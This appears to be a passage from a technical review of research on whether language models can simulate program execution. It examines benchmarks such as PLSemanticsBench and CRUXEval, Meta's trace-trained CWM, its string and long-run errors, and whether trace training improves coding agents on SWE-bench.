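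One safeguard is to test a model only on problems posted after its training cutoff. LiveCodeBench makes this possible by collecting programming contest problems with their dates, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*. The benchmark includes an output-prediction task modelled on CRUXEval-O. The safeguard doesn't work for models trained after the problems came out.

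Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested for recall more directly. They took programs from LiveCodeBench and ClassEval, a collection of Python classes, and had GPT-4o write new inputs that led to different outputs. They removed cases with few possible outputs, such as True or False, and counted how often a model's prediction matched the old output. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output in nine cases with the original names, five with hard-to-distinguish variable names and three with misleading ones. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek V3 never gave an old LiveCodeBench output. Le and colleagues conclude that familiar names help models retrieve memorised answers. The counts are small, but the GPT-5.2 results include no such direct evidence.

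### What names contribute

Renaming can lower a model's accuracy for reasons other than memorisation of the original program. Le and colleagues tested four kinds of new names on 96 of the more complex LiveCodeBench programs: plain placeholders such as var1, lookalike strings made of characters such as 1 and l, terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, and names that suggested the wrong behaviour. All four models did worst with the lookalike strings. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 56.4% and DeepSeek V3's from 99.3% to 91.8%. Misleading names reduced accuracy much less. GPT-4o scored 82.3% with them, compared with 82.9% with the original names.

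Replacing names with lookalikes did more harm than replacing them with the wrong words, which suggests that the models had trouble telling the variables apart. The same difficulty would slow down a person tracing the code. If the models used names mainly to look up stored answers, the two replacements should have done about equal harm. On ClassEval, the most harmful kind of name varied by model, but that test used only 37 programs.

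Misleading names seem to matter more when the task is to say what code is for. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave functions the names of variables from unrelated code and had models summarise them, match them to descriptions or complete them. The models' answers often moved toward what the borrowed names suggested. Names had less effect in a control task where models could infer a variable's type from the surrounding code. None of these tasks asked models to predict output, and most of the models were from 2024 or earlier. Shen and colleagues also cite research in which misleading cues gave human programmers false first impressions of code, so a reader who is swayed by names may still be able to trace a program.

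### Changing the rules of the language

A more radical test changes what the code means. Thimmaiah and colleagues did this in PLSemanticsBench, using a small language resembling C. Each prompt contains the language's formal rules and a program, and the main task is to give the final value of every variable. In one version, familiar operators have swapped meanings, so that + subtracts, * divides and < means "greater than". If y is 5 and i is 2, y = y + i must set y to 3. In another version, unfamiliar symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, and the rules define each symbol.

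The programs come in three sets. People adapted the first from public coding problems, using random strings as variable names, and its programs have a median length of 19 lines. A language model translated the second from contest solutions. A fuzzer randomly generated the third, whose programs have a median length of 794 lines and contain deeply nested loops and conditions. The table shows the share of programs for which three of the eleven models predicted the entire final state correctly.

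| Model | Human-written: usual rules | Human-written: swapped operators | Human-written: new symbols | Random: usual rules | Random: swapped operators | Random: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% | 69% | 26% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% | 51% | 14% | 23% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% | 16% | 0% | 3% |

Weaker models did far worse with swapped operators. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason fell from 88% to 2%, but it still got 58% with the new symbols. It could evidently apply unfamiliar rules to some extent, but struggled when a symbol already had a strong meaning. Prompting models without built-in reasoning to write out their steps (chain-of-thought prompting) raised their scores by nearly 50 points under the usual rules, but they still got no more than 8% with swapped operators. In a separate multiple-choice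 test, most models matched the formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so difficulty reading the notation can't explain most of these failures.

The notation used for the rules could still affect a model's score. The table uses a notation that describes execution in fairly large steps. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the swapped rules in a notation with smaller steps, QwQ 32B's score on the human-written programs fell from 71% to 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with the smaller steps, so at least one model could follow both notations.

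A model can fail this test and still simulate ordinary code well, just as a Python interpreter runs code correctly even though no prompt can change how it adds two numbers with +. The test measures whether a model can follow a transition function given in the prompt, which is a different skill from having learned the one for Python. Success is more informative than failure, because Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't have scored 97% with swapped operators by relying on how such code normally behaves.

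The random programs show the limits of that success. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% of the translated programs right under the usual rules, but only 69% of the random ones. With swapped operators, it got 85% and 26% right, respectively. Run length is not the main difference between the two sets, since the median is 190 steps for the random programs and 180 for the translated ones. The random programs have no recognisable purpose that would help a model guess the result. They are also much larger than the others, so it is hard to say how much the lack of purpose matters.

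Thimmaiah and colleagues also had models write the full execution trace, including every rule applied. Even on the human-written programs, the best score was 35%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predicted at least 94% of the final states correctly on the same programs. The gap is partly due to stricter scoring, since one wrong rule name makes a whole trace wrong. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

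### Predicting whether a program will run

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail these tests because the answers are so long. They gave models the rules and a program, and had them predict only whether the program runs successfully and, if it doesn't, which rule it breaks. They took 491 working programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five broken copies of each. The faults were a `break` or a `continue` outside any loop, a division by zero, a remainder by zero, and an undeclared variable.

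All the models tested were open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families, with at most 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B did best overall. Random guessing would score about 17%.

| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | Usual rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written programs | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Translated programs | 98% | 75% | 92% |
| Random programs | 89% | 58% | 68% |

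Most of the other models did worse with new symbols than with swapped operators, the reverse of PLSemanticsBench. The median fall on human-written programs was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped operators. The choice of faults probably explains some of this. Two of the five involve `break` and `continue`, which the new symbols replace but the operator swap does not change. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on those two fell most when the symbols changed.

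Division by zero is a weak point of the operator swap, because division is now written with *. A model that got everything right except division by zero would score 83%, and no model scored above 81% on the human-written programs with swapped operators. Much of the best models' loss may therefore come from still treating / as division, rather than from a general inability to use the rules.

Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on what they learned in training instead of systematically applying the rules in the prompt. Their task is a limited test of simulation, because a reader can spot a `break` outside a loop or an undeclared variable without working out any values. Their scoring is also strict. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder by zero but was marked wrong for citing rule 24 instead of rule 23. The study also leaves open how well the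 strongest commercial models would do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the same human-written programs in PLSemanticsBench suggest that the performance of some would drop much less when the rules change.

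## A model trained to simulate Python line by line

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained neural networks to read short programs one character at a time and produce their outputs. In *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues later found that language models predict a program's output more accurately if they first write out the lines it runs and the values of its variables.

Meta trained CWM on traces of this kind on a far larger scale. *CWM* starts from the premise that ordinary training teaches a model what code looks like, but programming also requires knowing what code does when it runs.

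### What CWM learned from

CWM is a 32-billion-parameter Transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. Meta first trained it on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion in mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and final tuning that uses specialised data. Recorded runs of Python programs and recorded sessions of coding agents, both collections that Meta built for this model, together made up 30% of the mid-training data.

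Most of the recorded runs come from over 120 million Python functions that Meta gathered online. Meta used a fuzzer and a language model to produce inputs, ran the functions, and recorded the local variables at each line. The model's download page, *Code World Model (CWM)*, lists over 200 million traces, probably because many functions ran on more than one input. Meta also traced the tests of more than 21,000 software repositories and about 33,000 solutions to programming contest problems, some of which were incorrect. Incorrect solutions are just as useful, because the model has to predict what code does, even when that differs from what its author intended.

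Each step of a trace has two parts. The local variables come first, with the values they hold just before a line runs, and the line itself comes next. Two dots replace any value that hasn't changed since the previous step. These are two consecutive steps from the last pass through the loop in f(1, 3), without the special markers that separate the parts:

| Variables before the line runs | Line that runs |
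|---|---|
| `{"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "..", "i": "2"}` | `y += y * i` |
| `{"a": "..", "b": "..", "y": "6", "i": ".."}` | `for i in range(b):` |

The result of the multiplication appears in the second row, when the program is about to return to the top of the loop. To get 6, the model needs the old value of y, which it wrote as "2" in the step just before these two, when the program last returned to the top of the loop. If the line had used a, the model would have had to retrieve its value from the start of the function, the last place where the trace shows it.

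The traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to a file.

The agent sessions cover some of those outside effects. Meta collected 3 million sessions in which other language models tried to fix real issues in software repositories or bugs that Meta had inserted, for example by swapping two variables. CWM learned to predict both the agent's next command and the environment's response, although Meta left a random half of the responses out of the training signal because they varied little. Meta kept the sessions in which the agent failed, since a failed repair still shows how the environment responds.

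### How accurate its traces are

On CRUXEval programs, CWM correctly predicts all the variables at 96.9% of steps and the next line at 96.5%. It correctly predicts the final output for 88.0% of the programs. On new functions from the same source as its training data, it scores 96.4% on variables, 98.0% on the next line and 94.4% on the final output.

Per-step accuracy can make a trace look more reliable than it is. Judging by Meta's token counts, an average CRUXEval trace has about 20 steps. If each step had an independent 3.1% chance of a wrong value, only about 53% of 20-step traces would have every value right. CWM predicts the output correctly far more often than that, so its errors probably cluster in a minority of traces. We would expect this if one wrong value tends to lead to others later in the trace. Some wrong values may also never affect the output.

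Meta compared four ways of getting an output from CWM, both before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage of its training.

| How CWM answers CRUXEval-O | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the output directly | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Uses the trace format but jumps to the return value | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Writes the full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasons in words | 83.3% | 94.3% |

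The final model is most accurate when it reasons in words, but this takes an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for a full trace. Before reinforcement learning, tracing was more accurate. Reinforcement learning rewarded CWM for solving programming and mathematics problems, which gave it a lot of practice at reasoning in words and none at writing traces. The 6.6-point gap in the final model may therefore reflect its training more than any basic weakness of traces.

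The two methods also fail on different programs. In one of Meta's examples, a loop repeatedly inserts an item from a list into the same list, so the other items keep shifting position. CWM traced this correctly, but when it reasoned in words, it gave the fourth item as 3 after the insertions had already changed it to 1.

Another example begins with this line:

```python
i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)
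```

Here `sequence` is "hosu" and `value` is "o", so `i` should be 1 − 1 = 0. The trace format treats each line as one step, however much work the line involves, and in its trace CWM wrote that `i` was 1. When it reasoned in words, it worked out the position of "o", the length of the string and the division separately, and got 0.

Later researchers have tried to combine the two. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes a training set of about 80 million traces that a language model rewrote as plain-language explanations. Meta had already included 75 million such explanations in CWM's training, partly because they can skip repetitive parts of a program's run.

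A trace can't show that a program never stops, because the trace would never end. Meta tested whether CWM could tell if programs always stop, using 230 small programs, half of which run forever on some input. CWM judged 94% of them correctly when it reasoned in words, but so did Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model of the same size without CWM's trace training. There is therefore no sign that trace training helped CWM on this task.

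CWM may have seen some CRUXEval answers in training, since the benchmark was already public and Meta doesn't list it among the benchmarks screened out of CWM's reinforcement-learning prompts. However, CWM's score of 94.4% on new functions suggests it doesn't depend on memorised answers.

### Why strings cause most of the errors

Meta released CWM's weights, so other researchers can study its mistakes. In early 2026, Rahmani ran it on CRUXEval-O in trace mode, and it scored 85.0%, slightly below Meta's result.

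Strings (sequences of characters) were the correct output for 46% of the questions but accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. CWM therefore got about 22% of string outputs wrong, compared with about 7% of other outputs. The pattern was similar on 723 questions made from HumanEval programs, where strings were 17% of outputs but 44% of wrong answers.

Rahmani attributes this mainly to tokenisation. Language models don't receive text as individual characters. A tokeniser first cuts it into tokens, and where it cuts depends on the neighbouring characters. One CRUXEval program splits the string "a-.-.b" wherever "-." occurs, which gives "a", an empty string and "b". By itself, "-." is a single token. Within the longer string, however, the tokeniser produces these five pieces:

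| Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | `-` | `.-` | `.` | `b` |

Both separators straddle a boundary between tokens, so the token for "-." never appears. CWM answered "a", "-" and "b".

Rahmani tested the effect of data type more directly by nesting simple functions, so that each worked on the result of the one before. With string functions, CWM's accuracy was 75% for two nested functions, 58% for three, 39% for four and 25% for five. Its accuracy was 100% for five nested functions on each of seven other data types, including numbers, lists and single characters.

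Accuracy falls more steeply than can be explained by errors on the individual functions. CWM averaged 95.3% on the string functions when it ran them one at a time, so if errors were independent, it should still have got about 79% of the five-function programs right. Combining the functions makes each one harder. Tokenisation is a plausible reason, because a string such as "q-G-j-U" breaks into less familiar pieces than an ordinary word.

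But the functions differ in difficulty as well as data type. Many of the non-string functions are very easy, such as doubling a number or adding a 0 to the end of a list. A string function might change the case of every other letter, which requires a correct decision about each character. The perfect scores also come from only ten programs per type, compared with 100 at each depth for strings.

Rahmani then took the programs that CWM had got wrong and rewrote them to make hidden steps visible, giving intermediate results their own variables and replacing some string operations with loops over single characters. This raised the CRUXEval-O score from 85.0% to 90.4%, but scores on nested string functions rose by only 3 to 5 points. Because Rahmani reran only the failures, the scores could not have gone down, and some of the gain may be luck. The small gain on nested functions doesn't rule out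 tokenisation as a cause of the errors, since the rewriting covered only operations that search for or replace a single character.

Some of the mistakes look more like misunderstandings of Python. For example, CWM sometimes got the results of `rstrip` and `swapcase` wrong in short programs. Rahmani gives good evidence that strings are CWM's main weakness in short programs, but it is less clear how much of that weakness comes from tokenisation.

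### What goes wrong in long runs

Each step CWM writes out takes about 25 tokens, so Rahmani's 8,000-token limit on these benchmarks allows about 320 steps, or 160 passes through a two-line loop like the one in f. Only 0.8% of the CRUXEval-O traces reached the limit, but 4.1% of those for the HumanEval programs did, and these accounted for nearly half of CWM's failures there.

Rahmani attributes these failures to the amount of text CWM had to write, not to mistakes in simulating the program. At least one example doesn't fit that explanation. It contains a loop that begins `for n in numbers[index:]` and inserts items into `numbers` on each pass. Rahmani lists it as an infinite loop, but Python copies that part of the list before the loop starts, so the insertions can't prolong it, and the correct output has only three items. A correct trace would have been short, so CWM probably ran out of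 tokens because it simulated the loop incorrectly.

Recording a program's state less often saves tokens. In *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a language model rewrote programs to record their state at 15 to 25 chosen points, such as the start of a function or a branch, instead of at every line. A model trained on these traces has to infer what happens between those points.

Rahmani also tested long runs of programs with no loops, strings or arithmetic. The test comes from Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, who compare it to a shell game, in which a player follows objects under cups as someone shuffles them. A program sets five variables to whole numbers and then shuffles their values with lines like this one:

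```python
a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d
```

The line assigns the old value of `c` to `a`, the old value of `e` to `b`, and so on, all at once. The model has to give the final values after 8 to 128 shuffles.

CWM's accuracy fell as the programs grew longer, and it collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. Most failures began when CWM copied out a line that didn't come next in the program, and from then on it was tracing a different program from the one in the prompt.

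Rahmani separated the two kinds of error with teacher forcing, which tests only a model's next prediction by giving it the correct previous step. He supplied the correct line each time and left CWM to predict the values. CWM got the final values right for 90% of the programs with 128 shuffles. That is equivalent to less than one mistake per thousand steps, since 0.9992¹²⁸ is about 0.9.

So CWM could update the variables but lost track of which line it was on. This is surprising because these programs have no branches, so the next line is always the one directly below. Part of the reason may be that the trace format doesn't number the lines, so CWM can mark its place only by copying the current line. There are 120 ways to arrange five variables, so a program with 128 shuffles must repeat some lines. After copying a repeated line, CWM has to look further back in the trace to tell which copy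 it has reached. Rahmani doesn't test this explanation. Ending each line with a numbered comment would be a simple test, because it would make every line unique.

### State in written text and state in activations

With teacher forcing, CWM kept track of five values over 128 shuffles, but its trace listed them after every shuffle, so it could always read the latest ones from the text. This is good evidence that CWM can compute a single transition, but not that its activations can carry a program state through many steps.

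On CRUXEval-O, CWM got 87.7% of outputs right when it wrote out every step and 58.1% when it predicted the return value directly. This suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on writing out the steps.

Siems, Rahmani and colleagues varied the amount of written state more systematically. They trained models on similar shuffling programs with `print` commands between the shuffles. Each `print` revealed only part of the current state, because printing every value would have let the model ignore all the earlier shuffles. They began with a small pre-trained Transformer from the Qwen family, with 0.6 billion parameters. Its accuracy dropped quickly as they spaced the `print` commands further apart, even when each shuffle swapped only two variables. When each shuffle could rearrange all five, the model failed unless a `print` followed every shuffle.

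The result was different for one type of recurrent network. A Transformer can look back at all the earlier text, whereas a recurrent network keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as it reads. In the linear recurrent networks that Siems and colleagues studied, the update is

H_new = A H_old + B,

where H is the memory, and A and B depend on the current token. In the type they used, called DeltaNet, A = I − βkkᵀ. Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1, and β is a number. The network learns to choose both k and β for each token.

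The range of β determines whether the network can perform a swap. Suppose the memory holds two values, and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2,

A = [1 0; 0 1] − [1 −1; −1 1] = [0 1; 1 0],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying by this matrix exchanges the two values exactly. With β = 1, it would replace both with their average, and the network would no longer know which was which. The standard DeltaNet limits β to between 0 and 1, so it can't make a clean swap. An extended version allows values up to 2.

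Siems and colleagues trained a standard DeltaNet, an extended DeltaNet and a Transformer from scratch, each with 280 million parameters. The training programs had up to 64 shuffles and up to 8 commands between `print` commands. Only the extended DeltaNet reliably learned the task. In all five training runs, it also succeeded on programs that were longer and had more commands between `print` commands than those it was trained on.

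They also found the component responsible, the only one in the network's layers that consistently set β close to 2. When they forced its β back below 1, the network lost track of the values. Doing the same to other components in that layer, one at a time, made no difference. This kind of intervention is needed to support the representation claim because it shows that the network's predictions depend on an internal mechanism for updating the state. But the result applies to a small network trained only on shuffles, not to CWM.

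These experiments also don't prove that a large Transformer can't track a program internally. CWM has more than 50 times as many parameters as the Qwen model and was trained on far more varied programs. But the experiments do suggest one reason CWM's training worked so well. The traces show the result of every line, so CWM could learn to simulate programs one step at a time without having to learn to track the state internally.

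### Why tracing involves no choice

Nobody chooses the "actions" in a trace, and this limits what a model can learn from them. In the transition function M(sₜ, aₜ), the action aₜ can vary, but in a trace it is itself a function of the state. If ℓ(s) is the line that the program runs in state s, then

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, ℓ(sₜ)),

and the prediction depends on sₜ alone. For any one program, the training data contains only one action for each state. Planning requires predictions for several actions from the same state.

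CWM may still be able to make such predictions, because its training data includes many lines acting on similar values. One of Rahmani's illustrations suggests this. With a = 6, b = 8 and c = 6, CWM generated the line `a, b, c = c, a, b`, which was not the next line of the program. It then gave the values as a = 6, b = 6 and c = 8, which is what that line would produce. A single example proves little, especially when two of the values are equal. Researchers could insert many wrong lines and check whether CWM predicts their effects as accurately as it predicts the effects of correct lines.

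Deciding which program to trace is a real choice. For example, an agent choosing between the two repairs to f could have CWM trace each repaired version. The action is then the edit, and each trace predicts what that edit would do. But something still has to propose the edits, compare the results with the test and pick one. Accurate tracing does none of this, so even a perfect tracing score would support the prediction claim but not the use claim.

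Meta also gave CWM some expected results of a function without the function's code. CWM wrote a trace that fit those results, for a function that adds two numbers. CWM had to decide what the lines of code would be, so this is closer to writing code than to simulating it. Meta presents it as an early example and gives no success rate.

CWM's agent sessions do contain choices, since the agent could have run a different command at each step. CWM learned to predict both the agent's commands and the environment's responses. However, a model can learn to imitate an agent's commands without using its own predictions of the responses to choose which command to run.

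### A neural debugger

*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) replaces the lines in CWM's traces with actions that come from outside the program. A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program and inspect its variables. The paper's neural debugger is a language model that takes five main commands and predicts, without running the program, what a debugger would show.

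| Command | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|
| Step into | The state at the next line, even if it is inside another function |
| Step over | The state at the next line of the current function, skipping any functions it calls |
| Step return | The state when the current function returns |
| Breakpoint | The state when the program next reaches a chosen line |
| Continue | Whether the program ends normally, ends with an error or never ends |

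At the start of f(1, 3), a programmer using a debugger could step to the next line or set a breakpoint at `return y`. With the breakpoint, the model would have to predict y = 6 without writing out any of the loop. Unlike CWM's traces, a debugger therefore allows several actions in the same state, each leading to a different prediction.

These commands select which moments of a run to show, but they don't change what the program does. For example, y ends up as 6 whether one sets a breakpoint at `return y` or takes a series of single steps.

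Beck and colleagues made their training data by choosing debugger commands at random and using CWM's recorded traces to work out what a debugger would have shown. They fine-tuned CWM on 50 billion tokens of this data and used the same data to train smaller models from scratch. The fine-tuned CWM correctly predicted the next state more than 90% of the time after a step into, step over, step return or breakpoint command. The next table shows the models' CRUXEval results when they had to jump from one end of a function to the other.

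| Model | Output, by step return | Output, by breakpoint | Input, by working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM, fine-tuned on 50 billion tokens | 77.9% | 83.2% | 66.5% |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, 150 billion tokens | 48.0% | 57.7% | 53.6% |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, 50 billion tokens | 34.4% | 44.9% | 40.7% |

Beck and colleagues think the model did better on breakpoints than on step return because the prompt for a breakpoint includes the line where the function returns, so the model doesn't have to find it.

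The original CWM scored 58.1% when it jumped to the return value, and the fine-tuned version scored 77.9% with step return. This 20-point gain means CWM's low score on jumps was at least partly due to its training rather than a fixed limit of its architecture. The gain also has some bearing on the representation claim, because a model that jumps must do any tracking of variables in its activations. But the model could have learned more shortcuts instead, which could raise its score without step-by-step tracking.

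Accuracy fell as the jumps skipped a larger share of the run, and it fell faster for the smaller models. The models predicted the next line reliably, and most of their errors were in the values of variables. On the shuffling programs, by contrast, CWM updated the values well but failed to track which line came next. This may be easier in an ordinary function because its lines usually differ from one another.

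The neural debugger can also run backwards. Given a function's return value, it can predict inputs that would have produced that value. Ordinary debuggers can step backwards only through a run that has already happened, but the neural debugger can start from any state given in the prompt.

Several inputs can lead to the same output, so the score depends on whether any input that works counts as correct. The fine-tuned CWM reproduced the benchmark's own input only 23.1% of the time, but 66.5% of its inputs gave the right output when Beck and colleagues ran the function on them.

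Siems and colleagues point out that in such cases a model needs to track a probability distribution over the possible states instead of one definite state. The same is true of forward runs that depend on chance. If a program swaps a and b with probability 0.5, a model should give each order a probability of 0.5 until a `print` command reveals the order. Siems and colleagues show mathematically that the linear recurrent networks that handle shuffling well can have trouble with such uncertainty. CWM's traces always record a single definite run, so CWM gets little direct practice at tracking several possible states at once.

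Beck and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could use a neural debugger to get feedback on code it can't run, but they did not test this with an agent. They trained the model on random commands, so it learned to predict what each command would reveal, but not which one would help find a bug. They leave the choice of commands to future coding agents.

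## Whether learning to simulate code makes a better coding agent

A model that traces code well may not use that ability to choose its edits. Training experiments can test indirectly whether it does. If a coding agent chooses edits by predicting what they would do, an agent that simulates code better should fix more bugs. Researchers can train one model with execution traces and a similar one without them, then compare how many software issues each resolves.

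Neither outcome would settle the question. Training on traces might help for another reason, such as exposing the model to more code, and an agent that already simulates code well enough to choose its edits might not benefit from simulating it better. But if a model gets much better at simulation and fixes no more bugs, poor simulation probably wasn't what limited it.

### Meta's comparison of training data

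Meta ran an experiment of this kind while developing CWM, comparing four models with 8 billion parameters each. The models shared their first 6 trillion tokens of training, then each had 1 trillion tokens of mid-training on a different mix of data. Meta added three collections in turn: pull requests (changes that programmers propose to projects on GitHub), Python execution traces, and recorded sessions of coding agents.

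| Data added in mid-training | CRUXEval-O | CRUXEval-I | Loss on human fixes | Loss on agent sessions | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 22.1% |

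The loss columns measure how improbable a text is under a model, so lower is better. The texts are the human fixes for SWE-bench Verified issues and the sessions of agents working on those issues. Meta measured the last column after a further round of fine-tuning and the others before it.

Training on pull requests raised the success rate by 4 points but barely improved output prediction. Then training on traces raised output prediction by 29 points and input prediction by almost 6, but the success rate fell by 0.2 points, or one issue out of 500. Human fixes and agent sessions also didn't become noticeably easier to predict. Training on agent sessions raised the success rate by 3.7 points and barely changed output prediction.

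This is good evidence that traces had no large effect on these agents, but they could have had a small one. A success rate of about 18% on 500 issues has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of 3 points. The benefit from agent sessions is uncertain for the same reason, and Meta reports no repeat runs. The models were also small, and Meta didn't put them through reinforcement learning, the stage in which CWM learned from its own attempts at agent tasks.

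The table also lacks a model trained on agent sessions without traces, so these four results can't rule out that the sessions helped only because the model had already learned from traces.

Imitating the agent's commands could have produced the last gain without any world modelling, since the model learned to predict those commands as well as the environment's responses. Meta could test this by training another model on the same sessions with every response left out of the training signal. Other kinds of data can also improve coding agents. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) trained models to fill in missing pieces of code, which requires no record of what the code does when it runs. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.8 to 3.2 points for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

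Rahmani cites Meta's report for the claim that code world models deliver "substantial gains on software engineering benchmarks". Meta's full mix of data did raise the score, but the traces had no measurable effect on it in this comparison.

### How CWM reached 65.8%

Meta's headline result for CWM is 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which CWM reached by generating many patches (sets of edits) and running tests to choose one. On a single attempt, it resolved 53.9% of the issues, averaged over four runs.

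For each issue, CWM writes 16 candidate patches and 40 new tests. The system throws out new tests that fail to reproduce the bug and keeps the five most common of the rest. It then runs the project's existing tests, keeps the patches that pass the most of them, runs the five new tests on those patches, and submits the one with the highest pass rate. When Meta instead submitted the patch CWM had written most often, without running any tests, the score was 58.4%, which is 4.5 points higher than a single attempt and 7.4 points lower than choosing by tests.

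None of this requires CWM to predict what a patch will do, so its 65.8% score is not evidence of internal simulation. Extra computation at test time also helps other agents. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), whose title does not refer to execution traces, it raised a 30-billion-parameter agent's score from 63.5% to 71.2%.

The single-attempt score doesn't isolate the effect of simulation either. CWM could take up to 128 turns, run shell commands, and was prompted to run code extensively to check its work. The score also depended heavily on its tools. The same model, with the same ability to trace Python, scored 42.1% when Meta limited it to shell commands and 37.6% in Mini-SWE-Agent, an agent program from another group.

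Practice as an agent mattered too. CWM resolved almost no issues before it had examples in the right format, because it made formatting errors. Meta used reinforcement learning to produce successful sessions, trained the model on the best of them, and repeated the process. With each round, the score before the final stage of reinforcement learning rose, from 30% to 37% and then 43%. *daVinci-Env* (2026) later reached 62.4% with a model of CWM's size by fine-tuning on agent sessions in runnable copies of real repositories.

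### Comparisons with Qwen3-32B

Trace training might improve a model's general understanding of programs without making it a better agent. Meta's termination test, HaltEval-prelim, does not support this, because Qwen3-32B matched CWM on it without CWM's trace training. The test uses Python translations of C programs from software-verification collections. A model that judges that a program can run forever must supply an input, and it gets credit only if the program is still running on that input after five seconds.

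The two models tied at 94% when they reasoned at length, which left little room for either to show an advantage. Qwen3-32B scored higher in the other two conditions, with 49% against 37% when answering directly and 68% against 55% with brief written reasoning. Always answering that the program stops would score 50%.

CWM's lead over Qwen3-32B is clearest on the task closest to CWM's trace training. Without reasoning, it scored 83.4% on CRUXEval-O against Qwen3-32B's 72.5%. On two tests of writing short Python functions, it scored 3 points higher on HumanEval-Plus and 5 points lower on MBPP. The models come from different companies and differ in much more than trace training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Meta's experiment with the 8-billion-parameter models.

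### Smaller studies of trace training

In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on traces from about 300,000 Python functions. A version trained to give outputs directly got 49.3% of CRUXEval-O right, while versions trained to write a trace first got up to 79.7%.

They then tested whether this carried over to other tasks. They mixed traces or state predictions into ordinary coding examples, trained the base model on each mix, and tested each resulting model without having it write traces. GSM8K, in the last column, is a set of school mathematics problems.

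| Added to the coding examples | CRUXEval-O | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.4% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 66.3% |
| Traces that list only changed variables | 38.8% | 58.5% | 53.0% | 67.5% |
| Predictions one line ahead | 38.0% | 53.7% | 53.0% | 65.0% |
| Predictions up to ten lines ahead | 38.8% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 66.2% |

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues report "no conclusive improvements" on coding benchmarks. The best gain on HumanEval is 1.8 points, or three problems out of 164. Meta's CWM report nevertheless cites their study as evidence that execution traces improve code generation.

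When the models couldn't write out the steps, even their output prediction improved by only about 2 points (first column). Most of what they had learned seems to have depended on writing a trace, which they had no reason to do while solving an ordinary coding problem. This may be why so little carried over.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, compared five trace formats on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the models to repair faulty functions, with or without traces in the training examples, and then gave them general coding data. On repair, the best trace format for each model beat training without traces by 0.3 to 1.3 points. This is weak evidence that traces help, because picking the best of five formats favours lucky results. Of the 15 combinations of model and format, four did better than training without traces, nine worse and two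 the same.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that traces don't help models write new code, because a model without traces scored best in seven of nine tests. This comparison is misleading because all seven of those top scorers had also skipped the repair training. Models trained on traces outperformed models with the same repair training but no traces in 31 of 45 comparisons. They did better in 26 of 30 comparisons for Llama and Gemma combined, but in only 5 of 15 for DeepSeek-Coder.

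Traces may have produced these gains by limiting the damage that repair training did to some models, rather than by making them better at coding. Llama scored 27.3% on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench before any fine-tuning. Its score fell to 8.4% after repair training without traces, and to between 9.7% and 16.0% with them. The study's evidence on whether traces help models write code is therefore mixed, despite its negative conclusion.

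### Giving models real traces

A related way to test whether poor simulation limits a model's performance is to give it a correct execution trace, which perfect simulation would produce. *NExT* (2024), one of the positive studies that Wang and colleagues dispute, taught models to repair programs by reasoning about recorded traces.

Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, mostly tested models without training them. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a faulty program and a failing test, with or without a real trace of the failing run, and compared the fixes on three collections of bugs. For GPT-4, the trace raised the share of working fixes from 49.3% to 51.1% on one collection and from 52.9% to 55.8% on another, but lowered it from 79.1% to 73.7% on the third. GPT-3.5 did worse with traces on all three.

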